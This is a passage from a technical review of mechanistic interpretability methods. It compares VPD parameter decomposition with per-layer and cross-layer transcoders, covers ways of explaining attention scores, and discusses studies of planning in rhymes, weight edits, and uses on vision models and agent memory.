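If a dictionary splits general features into narrow ones, enlarging it should increase the number of units in use. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in their main decomposition. The number of live subcomponents stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, with little change in sparsity or accuracy. PLTs and CLTs used nearly all their features at both sizes, roughly 4,000 and 32,000. The team saw the same behaviour in every other model it decomposed, including toy models and a small language model trained on simple stories.

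"Alive" here means active at least once in every million tokens. The figure of 9,972 for the main decomposition counts subcomponents whose average importance is above one in a million. Importance cannot exceed 1, so each of those subcomponents must have an importance above 0 on more than one token in a million. If both counts covered the same matrices and treated any importance above 0 as activity, the count in this experiment would be at least 9,972. It is smaller, so it must use a stricter definition of activity or cover fewer matrices, perhaps only those in the MLPs.

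New units in a larger transcoder might also be real discoveries rather than pieces of split features. To check for splitting, the team compared the directions that units write between small and large versions of each method, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the smaller PLT, 57.0% of features had more than one match in the larger one, as expected if general features had split. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

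The steady number of live pieces is good evidence that VPD resists splitting. The 2.7% is weaker evidence, because a subcomponent with no counterpart at all in another run also counts as unsplit, and this may be common. When the team repeated training with five different random seeds, it looked up each unit's most similar counterpart in another run and averaged the similarities:

| Method | Average similarity of the best match |
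|---|---|
| PLTs, standard training | 0.81 |
| CLTs, standard training | 0.61 |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| PLTs, end to end | 0.44 |
| CLTs, end to end | 0.35 |

Whole subcomponents match even less well, at 0.28, because the similarity of two rank-one subcomponents is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. This is far above the 0.01 that random starting weights give. But standard transcoders are clearly more reproducible than VPD on this measure, because VPD finds a stable number of subcomponents that are not the same in every run.

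Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much agreement between seeds matters. They suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, and they consider faithfulness more important. They may be right, but if there are many valid decompositions, it is harder to call the subcomponents from any one run "the network's mechanisms".

### Robustness to worst-case removal

The team also let an optimiser search for the most damaging removals that the importances allowed, with the same settings for all 128 texts in a batch. The damage depended on how long it searched:

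| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, Goodfire notes in its web version of the paper that setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. A divergence of 0.83 means that the original model assigns the tokens it would choose about 2.3 times the probability that the masked model does, on a geometric average. At 25.3, the factor is almost 100 billion. After 20 steps, the masked model still produces text that makes some sense. After 160 steps, its predictions bear no useful relation to the original's, even though the optimiser has changed only pieces classed under VPD as partly or wholly unnecessary.

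The decomposition is therefore only partly faithful by the team's own definition of mechanistic faithfulness. An importance of 0 shows that ordinary removals of a piece are usually harmless, but the model may still use the piece.

Complete robustness may still be the wrong target, because an adversary can exploit the noise from idle circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that these circuits are slightly involved in the computation, but they think leaving them out is usually worthwhile because the description becomes much shorter and stays "mostly" faithful.

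By this argument, some of the failures in the table are excusable, but probably not all. Noise that differs from text to text should be hard to exploit with one setting shared by 128 texts, so the collapse after 160 steps suggests that some of the faults are systematic. The team expects that training with a better adversary can achieve substantially more robustness.

The figures don't show whether VPD or transcoders are better, because transcoders pass this test automatically. Inactive transcoder features have a strength of 0 and write nothing, so removing any combination of them changes nothing. A parameter subcomponent that VPD marks as unneeded usually still writes something, because the input nearly always points slightly along the direction it reads. The risk with transcoders is that their active features describe steps the MLP does not take, which removing inactive features cannot reveal.

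### Small graphs that predict too well

The choice of test also affects explanations of single predictions. The graph of 14 subcomponents for the closing bracket after "< u , v" failed under adversarial masks. When Bushnaq and colleagues included the adversary in the search, they found a graph of 158 subcomponents.

The small graph is partly right, since the two pieces that contribute most to the bracket, one in the third layer's MLP and one in the fourth's, are the same in both graphs. Removing them individually from the original model lowers the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.158 and 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then predicts other closing marks instead, such as a round bracket, so these pieces seem to supply the information that the open bracket is angled.

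The small graph shows the third layer's attention fetching information about the opening bracket, but it wrongly leaves out the second layer's attention. In the larger graph, the second layer's attention first brings forward a signal that a bracket is open, and this signal helps form the query that the third layer uses to find the bracket. The original model depends on attention in both layers. Removing the relevant third-layer attention outputs lowers the bracket's probability to 0.02, and removing the second-layer ones lowers it slightly further.

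Another example shows why the simpler test is easy to pass. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team found a graph of six subcomponents that gives it 0.895, and 0.969 with random masks. The graph also works for "The lady lost". These results could suggest that the six subcomponents produce the prediction and the rest of the network interferes with it.

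With adversarial masks, however, the probability falls below 0.0005. The six subcomponents promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the network that promote other words. When everything else is switched off, those parts are absent and the graph scores higher than the original model, so such a score is a warning sign. The probability also fell below 0.0005 for the 14-subcomponent graph found by searching with random masks.

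A graph of 150 subcomponents keeps "her" at 0.443 under adversarial masks, much closer to the original's 0.586. But the adversary in this test took only four steps. The whole decomposition breaks down under a long search, so the larger graphs might too. The larger graphs describe the computation better than the small ones, but they are still incomplete. They are also much harder to read, and the team traced only a few paths through them.

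### Tests by other researchers

The nearest thing to an independent check is *Weights Read and Write Features*, which comes from the University of Florida. It applies VPD to one matrix in each of three larger language models. The competitors are a transcoder that imitates the same matrix and the paper's own method, ASPD, which ties each piece of a matrix to a sparse feature of the residual stream. These are the scores for finding the intruder, where guessing gives 0.20:

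| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

VPD scored close to chance on the two larger models, and this time ignoring importances of 0.1 or less did not help. Its pieces were also poor tools for editing. The experimenters chose the pieces that most affected a particular SAE feature, removed them, and compared the change in that feature with the changes in others. VPD's pieces were no more selective than randomly chosen ones, while the transcoder's were 2.5 to 4.3 times as selective.

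These results give serious reason to doubt how well VPD carries over to larger models, but they do not overturn the comparison on the small one. Here VPD trained on 2 billion tokens instead of the original 13 billion and had a much smaller importance predictor. The penalty on importances had a twentieth of its original weight, and the term that makes the pieces add up to the matrix had one ten-thousandth. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the importance penalty and the learning rates usually need extensive tuning for each new model. The transcoder also had an easier task than usual, because a single matrix has no non-linear step to imitate. Both groups had a stake in the outcome, since Goodfire tested its own method against transcoders and the Florida group was promoting a rival to VPD.

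No other group appears to have repeated the comparison on the 67-million-parameter model, although Goodfire has released its code. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon case study, reused the model and its subcomponents for fine-tuning. Results improved after a switch to a single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. This is modest evidence that some subcomponents do what their descriptions suggest, but the case study did not test whether transcoders would have worked as well.

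## Which methods can explain attention?

An attribution graph built from transcoders shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens. Because researchers freeze the attention patterns, the graph leaves out the QK circuit that produced them.

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which their graphs were essentially useless because the graphs don't explain why a model attends to one token and not another. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to choose the year in which World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter itself and to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because the model chose by attending to one option and not the others.

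Freezing is still normal practice. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses it, and Barez and colleagues describe it as part of circuit tracing in their November 2026 survey.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting up the attention score xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK is the head's QK circuit and xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual streams at the current token and an earlier one. An SAE writes each stream as a sum of features, so one can multiply out the two sums:

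score = Σₐ Σ_c zₐ z_c (dₐᵀ W_QK d_c) + terms for the SAE's bias and errors

Here a runs over the features active on the current token and c over those active on the earlier token. If feature a has strength 3, feature c has strength 2, and the number in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If either feature is absent, the pair adds nothing.

The terms add up exactly to the score, but there are many of them. If each token has 100 active features, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two tokens. Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by size and examine the largest.

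The attention a token gets also depends on the other tokens' scores, because a function called the softmax turns all the scores into shares that add up to 1. If a head can attend to only two tokens, a token with a score of 5 gets 95% of the attention when the other scores 2, but only 12% when the other scores 7. The method can split up the other tokens' scores too, but researchers still have to find by hand which of those tokens are important.

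### Finding the heads that carry a link

Using these lists requires knowing which heads matter for a given link in the graph. In a transcoder graph, a link between distant layers can pass through several heads in a row. If each layer has 12 heads and a route can also skip any layer, there are 13⁵ (about 371,000) routes through five layers.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAE features from the residual stream at every layer. Each link then covers one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. Head h's contribution to a link from source feature s to target feature t is

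loading = z_s z_t · (d_tᵀ W_O W_V d_s) · attention

where W_O and W_V belong to head h, and the last factor is how much the head attends from the target's token to the source's token.

Links between SAE features, unlike those between transcoder features, may hold only for the prompt under study. Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that replace the attention layers or add features for their outputs, but errors built up across layers until error terms dominated the graphs.

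### What the case studies found

For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the older graph only linked "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". The new method finds two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads match a "first name" feature on that token with a "title before a name" feature on the "Aunt" before it, which brings over the information that Sally is an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles.

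Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the information available for copying was unchanged.

In the multiple-choice example, the heads that fetch "B" respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of an option. These heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, but do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer. Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model recognises the correct option, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

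In another case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they don't. Each group writes different information, which leads to "Yes" or "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

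When the researchers replaced some of the "yellow" signal with "red" in these heads' queries, attention shifted from the first group to the second and the answer changed to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. A frozen graph could show that information came from "banana", but not that the match between "banana" and the colour determined which heads fetched it.

These results come from a few chosen prompts, and the explanations usually involve many heads. In the "Sally" experiment, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to a token, later heads compensate by attending to it instead. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

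### When several heads share a computation

Reading heads one at a time can be misleading if they work together. Suppose two heads attend to the subject of a sentence. One copies its gender and number, while the other copies its number with the sign reversed. The layer adds the outputs, so only the gender gets through. Anyone who looked at only one head would wrongly conclude that the layer passes on the number.

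Attention superposition is the idea that a layer packs many such computations into fewer heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used multi-token transcoders to look for it in an 18-layer model. Each transcoder feature reads from one token and writes to another through a learned mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret.

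They also trained one dictionary on the value vectors of two layers together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries with the same error. They take this as evidence that attention computations span layers. But heads compute their value vectors from the residual stream, so features that persist across layers could explain much of the reduction, as they could for crosscoders.

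*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each attention layer with a much wider one, called Lorsa. For a Pythia-160M layer with 12 heads, Lorsa has about 6,000 narrow heads, each of which writes along a single direction. Only the 64 most active heads contribute at each token. In automated tests, these heads were about as interpretable as SAE features.

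Some units do very specific jobs. When Llama 3.1 8B is given "36+62=", three units fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another mainly to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three.

He and colleagues counted how many original heads it takes to supply 90% of each unit's output. In Pythia-160M, about half of the units came from a single head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more. Elsewhere they say that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which matches these counts only if "several" means three or more.

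These figures show that the learned units often combine heads, but the heads need not be in superposition. One unit, which repeats the word "you" when the text has an earlier pattern to copy, draws almost equally on two heads. Both heads are known to copy repeated patterns in general, so the unit may merge two heads that do the same thing.

Lorsa doesn't make the choice of token much simpler either. Groups of 64 units share their query and key weights, and each group uses as many dimensions to match tokens as an original head. He et al. found that using fewer dimensions made the replacement much less accurate.

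The same team has since combined Lorsa with transcoders to form complete replacement models, which it announced in February 2026 in the notes to OpenMOSS's software package, *Llamascopium*. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to each attention unit in these models' graphs. Users can therefore apply the idea behind Kamath and colleagues' method to units that may span several heads.

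### Splitting the query and key weights

Bushnaq and colleagues use VPD to divide the attention matrices themselves. Each query or key subcomponent reads one direction of the residual stream and writes a vector that covers all the heads in the layer. Let u_{c,h} be the part that query subcomponent c writes in head h, and u′_{k,h} the part that key subcomponent k writes there. Leaving out the small remainder that the subcomponents don't cover, the head's query and key are

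query = Σ_c (v_c · xᵢ) u_{c,h}

key = Σ_k (v′_k · xⱼ) u′_{k,h}

The score is the dot product of the two, which gives one term for each pair:

score = Σ_c Σ_k (v_c · xᵢ)(u_{c,h} · u′_{k,h})(v′_k · xⱼ)

The first and last factors depend on the text, while the middle one comes from the weights. If a query subcomponent's input is 2, a key subcomponent's input is 3 and the middle factor is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. In another head, where the middle factor is −0.1, the same pair subtracts 0.6.

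The model also uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text. The middle factor therefore becomes u_{c,h} · R_τ u′_{k,h}, where R_τ is the rotation for two tokens τ positions apart. With this rotation, a pair can favour nearby tokens whatever the words are.

Bushnaq and colleagues use two measures of a pair's strength. The data-dependent measure is the pair's term in the score for two particular tokens. The static measure describes the pair in general, for each head and distance:

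static strength = ± ‖v_c‖ · ‖v′_k‖ · (u_{c,h} · R_τ u′_{k,h})

The lengths are needed because doubling v and halving u leaves the subcomponent unchanged. The sign shows whether the pair usually raises or lowers the score. It comes from the average inputs on tokens where each subcomponent matters, so the static measure also uses a little data. Since each head has its own softmax, Bushnaq and colleagues also subtract each head's average strength and divide by its standard deviation before comparing heads.

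They studied the second layer of their 67-million-parameter model most closely. It has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, so there are 720 pairs to consider. These are some of the pairs they interpreted:

| Query subcomponent matters on | Key subcomponent matters on | Apparent role of the pair | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.7% of tokens | 99.8% of tokens | Look at the previous few tokens | Several heads |
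| 96.7% of tokens | 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks | Look back to a boundary in the text | Almost every head, at different distances |
| Verbs such as "is" and "seems", mostly after "it" or "there" | "It" | Connect the verb to an earlier "it" | Mainly two heads |
| The same verbs | "There", "here" and "it" before such verbs | Connect the verb to an earlier "there", "here" or "it" | The same two heads |

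### Looking at the previous token

Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this layer, one head gives the previous token about 60% of its attention, and several others attend to it substantially. The two subcomponents in the first row of the table have the largest weights of their kind. Both have substantial weight in several heads, and their static strength is highest at short distances.

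When a subcomponent has weight in several heads, that is weak evidence that those heads share a computation, because VPD lets every subcomponent write to all heads, and in some of them the query and key parts might not interact. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore removed query subcomponents one at a time and measured average attention. Removing the subcomponent that matters on 96.7% of tokens greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect.

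This query subcomponent also works with other keys, including the one for text boundaries, so removing it doesn't test the previous-token pair alone. The researchers also subtracted only that pair's term from the scores. On individual prompts, this eliminated attention to the recent past in every head that had attended to it moderately or strongly. Together, the two tests are good evidence that this pair controls attention to recent tokens in several heads.

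It is less clear that the heads perform one joint computation. If several heads needed almost the same query signal at every token, VPD could supply it to all of them with one subcomponent. Splitting that subcomponent by head would increase the penalty on importance without improving the output.

The information the heads copy also fits this simpler explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads read from and found that they overlap about as much as random parts would, or slightly less. The heads may therefore share a rule for where to attend but copy different information. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak. They also use "attention head superposition" only for layers that spread computations over fewer heads than there are computations, which this example does not show.

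### An "it" and "is" detector

The third row of the table shows why a subcomponent's own activity may not reveal its role. The query subcomponent responds strongly to most verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". But the subcomponent usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "it is hard to move on". In "Senator Ensign was living", the subcomponent responds to "was" but isn't important.

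The key subcomponents explain the difference. One responds to "it" and, paired with the query subcomponent, raises the attention score between the verb and the pronoun. Without a suitable earlier word, the query subcomponent has little to match, so removing it hardly changes the output.

The detector can mistakenly link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, which suggests that the detector doesn't check the phrase's grammar. This fault is easy to see from the pair of subcomponents, but a description such as "finds the subject of the verb" would hide it.

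The evidence here is weaker than for the previous-token pair. It consists of the weights, the predicted importances and examples from text, with no separate ablation of the detector. The importances reflect what VPD learned from removing subcomponents during training, but they don't test this explanation. The detector also acts mainly in two heads, so it is a poor example of a computation spread across a whole layer.

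### How many dimensions does a match need?

VPD's success with rank-one query and key pieces may seem to conflict with an earlier failure by Jermyn and colleagues, who tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of query and key features that each read a single direction. They couldn't match the patterns well with a reasonable number of active pairs, and adding more features didn't help. Nearly all of the reconstruction came from about 1,000 features for copying repeated patterns. The team suspected that one dimension per feature was too few and moved on to features with several dimensions.

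Jermyn and colleagues allowed each query feature to interact with only one key feature, whereas any VPD query subcomponent can interact with any key subcomponent. A head with 15 query subcomponents can still match tokens along as many as 15 dimensions. VPD's training also compares the model's final outputs rather than its attention patterns. The results are therefore compatible, but VPD doesn't show that one pair is enough for each kind of attention.

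Other work suggests that a match often needs several dimensions. When Haiku completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", Kamath and colleagues find two independent matches. One connects "Mary" to the token after an earlier "Mary", and the other connects features for the names of aunts and uncles. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into small groups of dimensions. In large language models, it finds groups for categories of meaning and for binding, which tracks which things belong together. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) traces attention to low-dimensional signals that the model writes into tokens and later reads.

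Researchers also make different choices about whether to let units span heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) presents a transcoder for the attention layers of CLIP, a model that connects images and text. The transcoder has a separate encoder for each head so that features don't mix heads. This makes it easier to find and switch off one head's contribution, but a computation that two heads share will appear as at least two features.

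Further training can make a model rely on fewer heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 to use far fewer attention connections, then builds attribution graphs with a CLT. The retrained model needs 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs than the original to account for 90% of the attribution. In one example, five heads do what more than forty did before. Much of the spread across heads in ordinary GPT-2 may therefore be unnecessary, though the retrained model could also have learned a different way of doing the task.

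## What the methods have been used for, and at what scale

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) is the best-known application of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). This Anthropic study used a CLT to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then in commercial use, recalls facts, plans rhymes and adds numbers. The resulting graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. In those cases, changing features inside Haiku changed its answers much as the graphs predicted. Other researchers have since produced some of the same changes with simpler tools.

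### Two-step recall and rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains a path through Texas features, consistent with an intermediate step that identifies the state as Texas, and a direct path, which could have come from memorising a similar sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the second path by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself, after settling on the groups and their labels. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for "say a capital". Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but hardly affected the Texas ones. The researchers then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and substituted the California features that were active there for the Texas features in the original prompt. Haiku answered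 "Sacramento", as did Gemma 2 2B in a repeat of the test. If the answer came from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the swap would not have changed it, so the Texas step matters. Arora and colleagues later found the same step in Llama 3.1 8B using only neurons, so finding it does not require a CLT.

The second case concerns rhyming couplets. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break before the second line, although they had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

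They also suppressed both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, intervening at one token position at a time. This changed the last word only at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" there made the line end with the added word in 70% of cases. The word did not need to rhyme. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

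These interventions are strong because they change a whole line in a sensible way. Their effects are also measured in the model's actual output, which avoids the weakness of CLT perturbation tests many layers downstream. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether Haiku had no plan in the other poems or the CLT failed to capture it.

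### Two conditions for planning

A model can represent a future word without planning for it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, therefore sets two conditions that a claim of planning can fail:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce the word later than the very next token.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

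In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it processes "Texas". Removing that representation might stop the model from predicting "Austin" later, which would meet the first condition. But the model would probably still predict "is", so the second condition would not hold.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", and a model can reliably predict "an" only if it already represents the upcoming word "accountant". The two smallest models always predicted "a", while the largest predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct.

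Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) revealed features for the planned word even in models that often failed. Setting these features to zero made successful models less likely to say "an", and multiplying them by five greatly helped models that had failed. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

The "accountant" feature might happen to write in a direction that promotes "an". To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features, such as those for "say a or an". This test needs intermediate units to hold fixed, and the transcoder provides them.

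The couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, which meets the first condition. To test the second condition, they removed the last word from lines written with and without the intervention, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it filled in the missing word. The model was equally likely to produce that rhyme after either line, so the intervention had not changed the earlier words to suit it. They conclude that even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

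### The same changes without a transcoder

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, changed rhymes using only averages of activations. They collected 85 first lines for each of ten groups of rhyming words, and averaged the activations at the end of the line. The vector for changing one rhyme into another is

v = 1.5 · (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

Adding the steering vector v to the residual stream at one token and one layer changed the rhyme. In most of the 23 open models tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed. Earlier words in the line changed too. Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but after steering towards words like "night" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Similar vectors for answers to questions shifted the choice between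 "a" and "an" before the noun appeared.

A difference of averages can therefore produce both kinds of change seen in Haiku, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Maar and colleagues also point out that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the Haiku results, because the model is proprietary. But they knew from the Haiku study where to look and what to look for. Their main experiments also steer towards a group of rhyming words, while the CLT had separate features for "rabbit" and "habit".

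Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with 1 billion or more parameters, which seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen. The two teams used different tests for backward planning. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of the couplet, stopped steering, and checked whether the model completed the second line with the right rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering and checked whether the new line prepared for the rhyme better than the old one. A line that prepares for the rhyme only a little may pass the first test but fail the second.

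A model may not use a plan that can be read from its activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models tested. Ma and Rui then replaced the line-break activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never did. Those two models relied on the rhyming word itself throughout the second line.

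Ma and Rui also traced the effect in Gemma to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyming word to the line break. Changing only the information these heads carried produced the other rhyme 57% of the time. The experiments used just five pairs of prompts. However, they required no transcoder and found a route through attention that an ordinary attribution graph would leave partly unexplained.

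### Editing one piece of the weights

Parameter decomposition makes it possible to permanently edit one piece of a model's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to try to make their 67-million-parameter model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". Curvature-based edits also change weights, but they suppress memorised text in bulk rather than targeting one narrow behaviour.

The difficulty is that a colon usually has nothing to do with emoticons, so the edit must depend on context. They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon and very little else. They chose one, which reads a direction v and writes a direction u, and replaced what it writes:

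before: u(v · x)

after: −α · û(v · x)

Here û is a direction of length 1 that raises the score for the letter "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because v · x is negative at the start of an emoticon.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which fine-tune a model by adding a low-rank matrix to its weights. They compared the methods on how strongly each promoted "o" and how much it disturbed other predictions, measured by KL divergence.

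| Adapter's training set | On the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon | Across the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | Adapter better | Hand edit better |
| 947 examples | Adapter better | Adapter better |

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents. They think such edits are promising when labelled examples are scarce or when people need to understand the change. The hand edit used no new examples, but it depended on a decomposition trained on about 13 billion tokens, while the larger adapter was trained on fewer than 40,000. The adapters' training examples also came from places where the chosen subcomponent matters, so both methods relied on the decomposition to find the emoticons.

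The German case study gives somewhat better evidence. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes how training a single number, the multiplier on one subcomponent, reduced the same model's German to the level of random guessing. The training needed about four German tokens and raised the loss on English by less than 0.1. Adapters needed 32 tokens to do as well, and an adapter restricted to the same weight matrix needed fewer than 32 but more than the single multiplier.

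The training objective mistakenly protected only English, so the adapters also damaged French, Spanish and Italian. The single multiplier left French and Spanish almost untouched, as expected for a subcomponent labelled as German, but it did damage Italian. The case study describes the comparison as partly "cheating", because the decomposition and its labels had already used a lot of German text. When a reader asked in the discussion below it whether a sparse autoencoder would have done as well, the author replied that it was unclear what the equivalent edit would be, and did not run the test.

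### Images and agent memory

In 2026, researchers extended transcoders to models that handle images. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained PLTs for all 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, which takes images and text. When the model was given an image of Mars and the words "This is the planet", its features for the planet's appearance gradually led to features for its name. Suppressing the visual features for Mars and activating those for Earth changed the answer to Earth.

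Yang and colleagues also studied a picture of a hand with six fingers, in which the model counts five. The graph links features for the look of a hand directly to the number five, and they found no feature for six. They suspect that the image encoder fails to pass on information about the extra finger or that the model does not use it.

Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on a model whose MLPs they had replaced with transcoders, so their tests are weaker evidence about the original model than the Haiku tests are about Haiku. They show the transcoders' reconstruction error only as curves, and acknowledge that the manual work involved makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

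*DifFRACT* reports more careful tests on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. In three of the generator's layers, transcoders matched or slightly beat sparse autoencoders of the same design at the same sparsity. In ten intervention experiments, people judged the images without knowing which ones had been altered. One aim was to correct the generator's tendency to give objects their usual colour. With an equal number of changes, changing features chosen from an attribution graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone. It also ruined the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. This is direct evidence that the graph's links are useful, since choosing features by shared activity requires only a list of active features.

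*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used PLTs to study long-term memory in AI agents, a task with a clearer practical purpose. Such an agent extracts facts from a conversation, decides how to update its stored facts, and later uses them to answer questions. A mistake at any stage can lead to a fluent but wrong answer. In one case, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking.

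Mao and colleagues found that deciding how to update the store relies on different features than extracting facts and answering questions do. They used this difference to identify the stage where a failure occurred.

| Method | Failures traced to the right stage |
|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 76.2% |
| Language model judging the agent's record | 73.1% |
| Probe trained on hidden states | 67.4% |

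Unlike the probe, the transcoder method needed no labelled failures, but it outperformed the language model only slightly. It only reads features, because amplifying the features for extracting facts and answering questions proved unreliable in the full system. For the smallest model, the replacement and the original had the same top token 98.7% of the time. These prompts end in a fixed format that leaves few plausible next tokens, so agreement is easier to reach than it was for Anthropic's 18-layer model.

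Comparisons like this are rare. Lindsey and colleagues consider qualitative case studies the best way to judge a method's value, and the two weight edits were demonstrations on a model too weak for practical use. In this work, the memory diagnosis and the colour corrections come closest to testing the tools against plain alternatives on a job a developer might want done.

### Scale and cost

Transcoders had been applied to a production model by March 2025. A year later, the largest language model fully decomposed into parameter components had 67 million parameters. Google DeepMind's open PLTs cover a model about 400 times that size. *linkpost interpreting language model parameters* (2026), by the developers of VPD, describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Others have applied VPD to single matrices in models of up to 8 billion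 parameters, but no full decomposition of a language model with more than 67 million parameters seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The compute required is one likely reason. Training VPD used about a quarter as many tokens as training the original model, and VPD's importance predictor has eight times as many parameters as that model. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so training the predictor alone took about twice as much compute as training the original model. This estimate excludes the repeated runs of the original model that the adversary requires.

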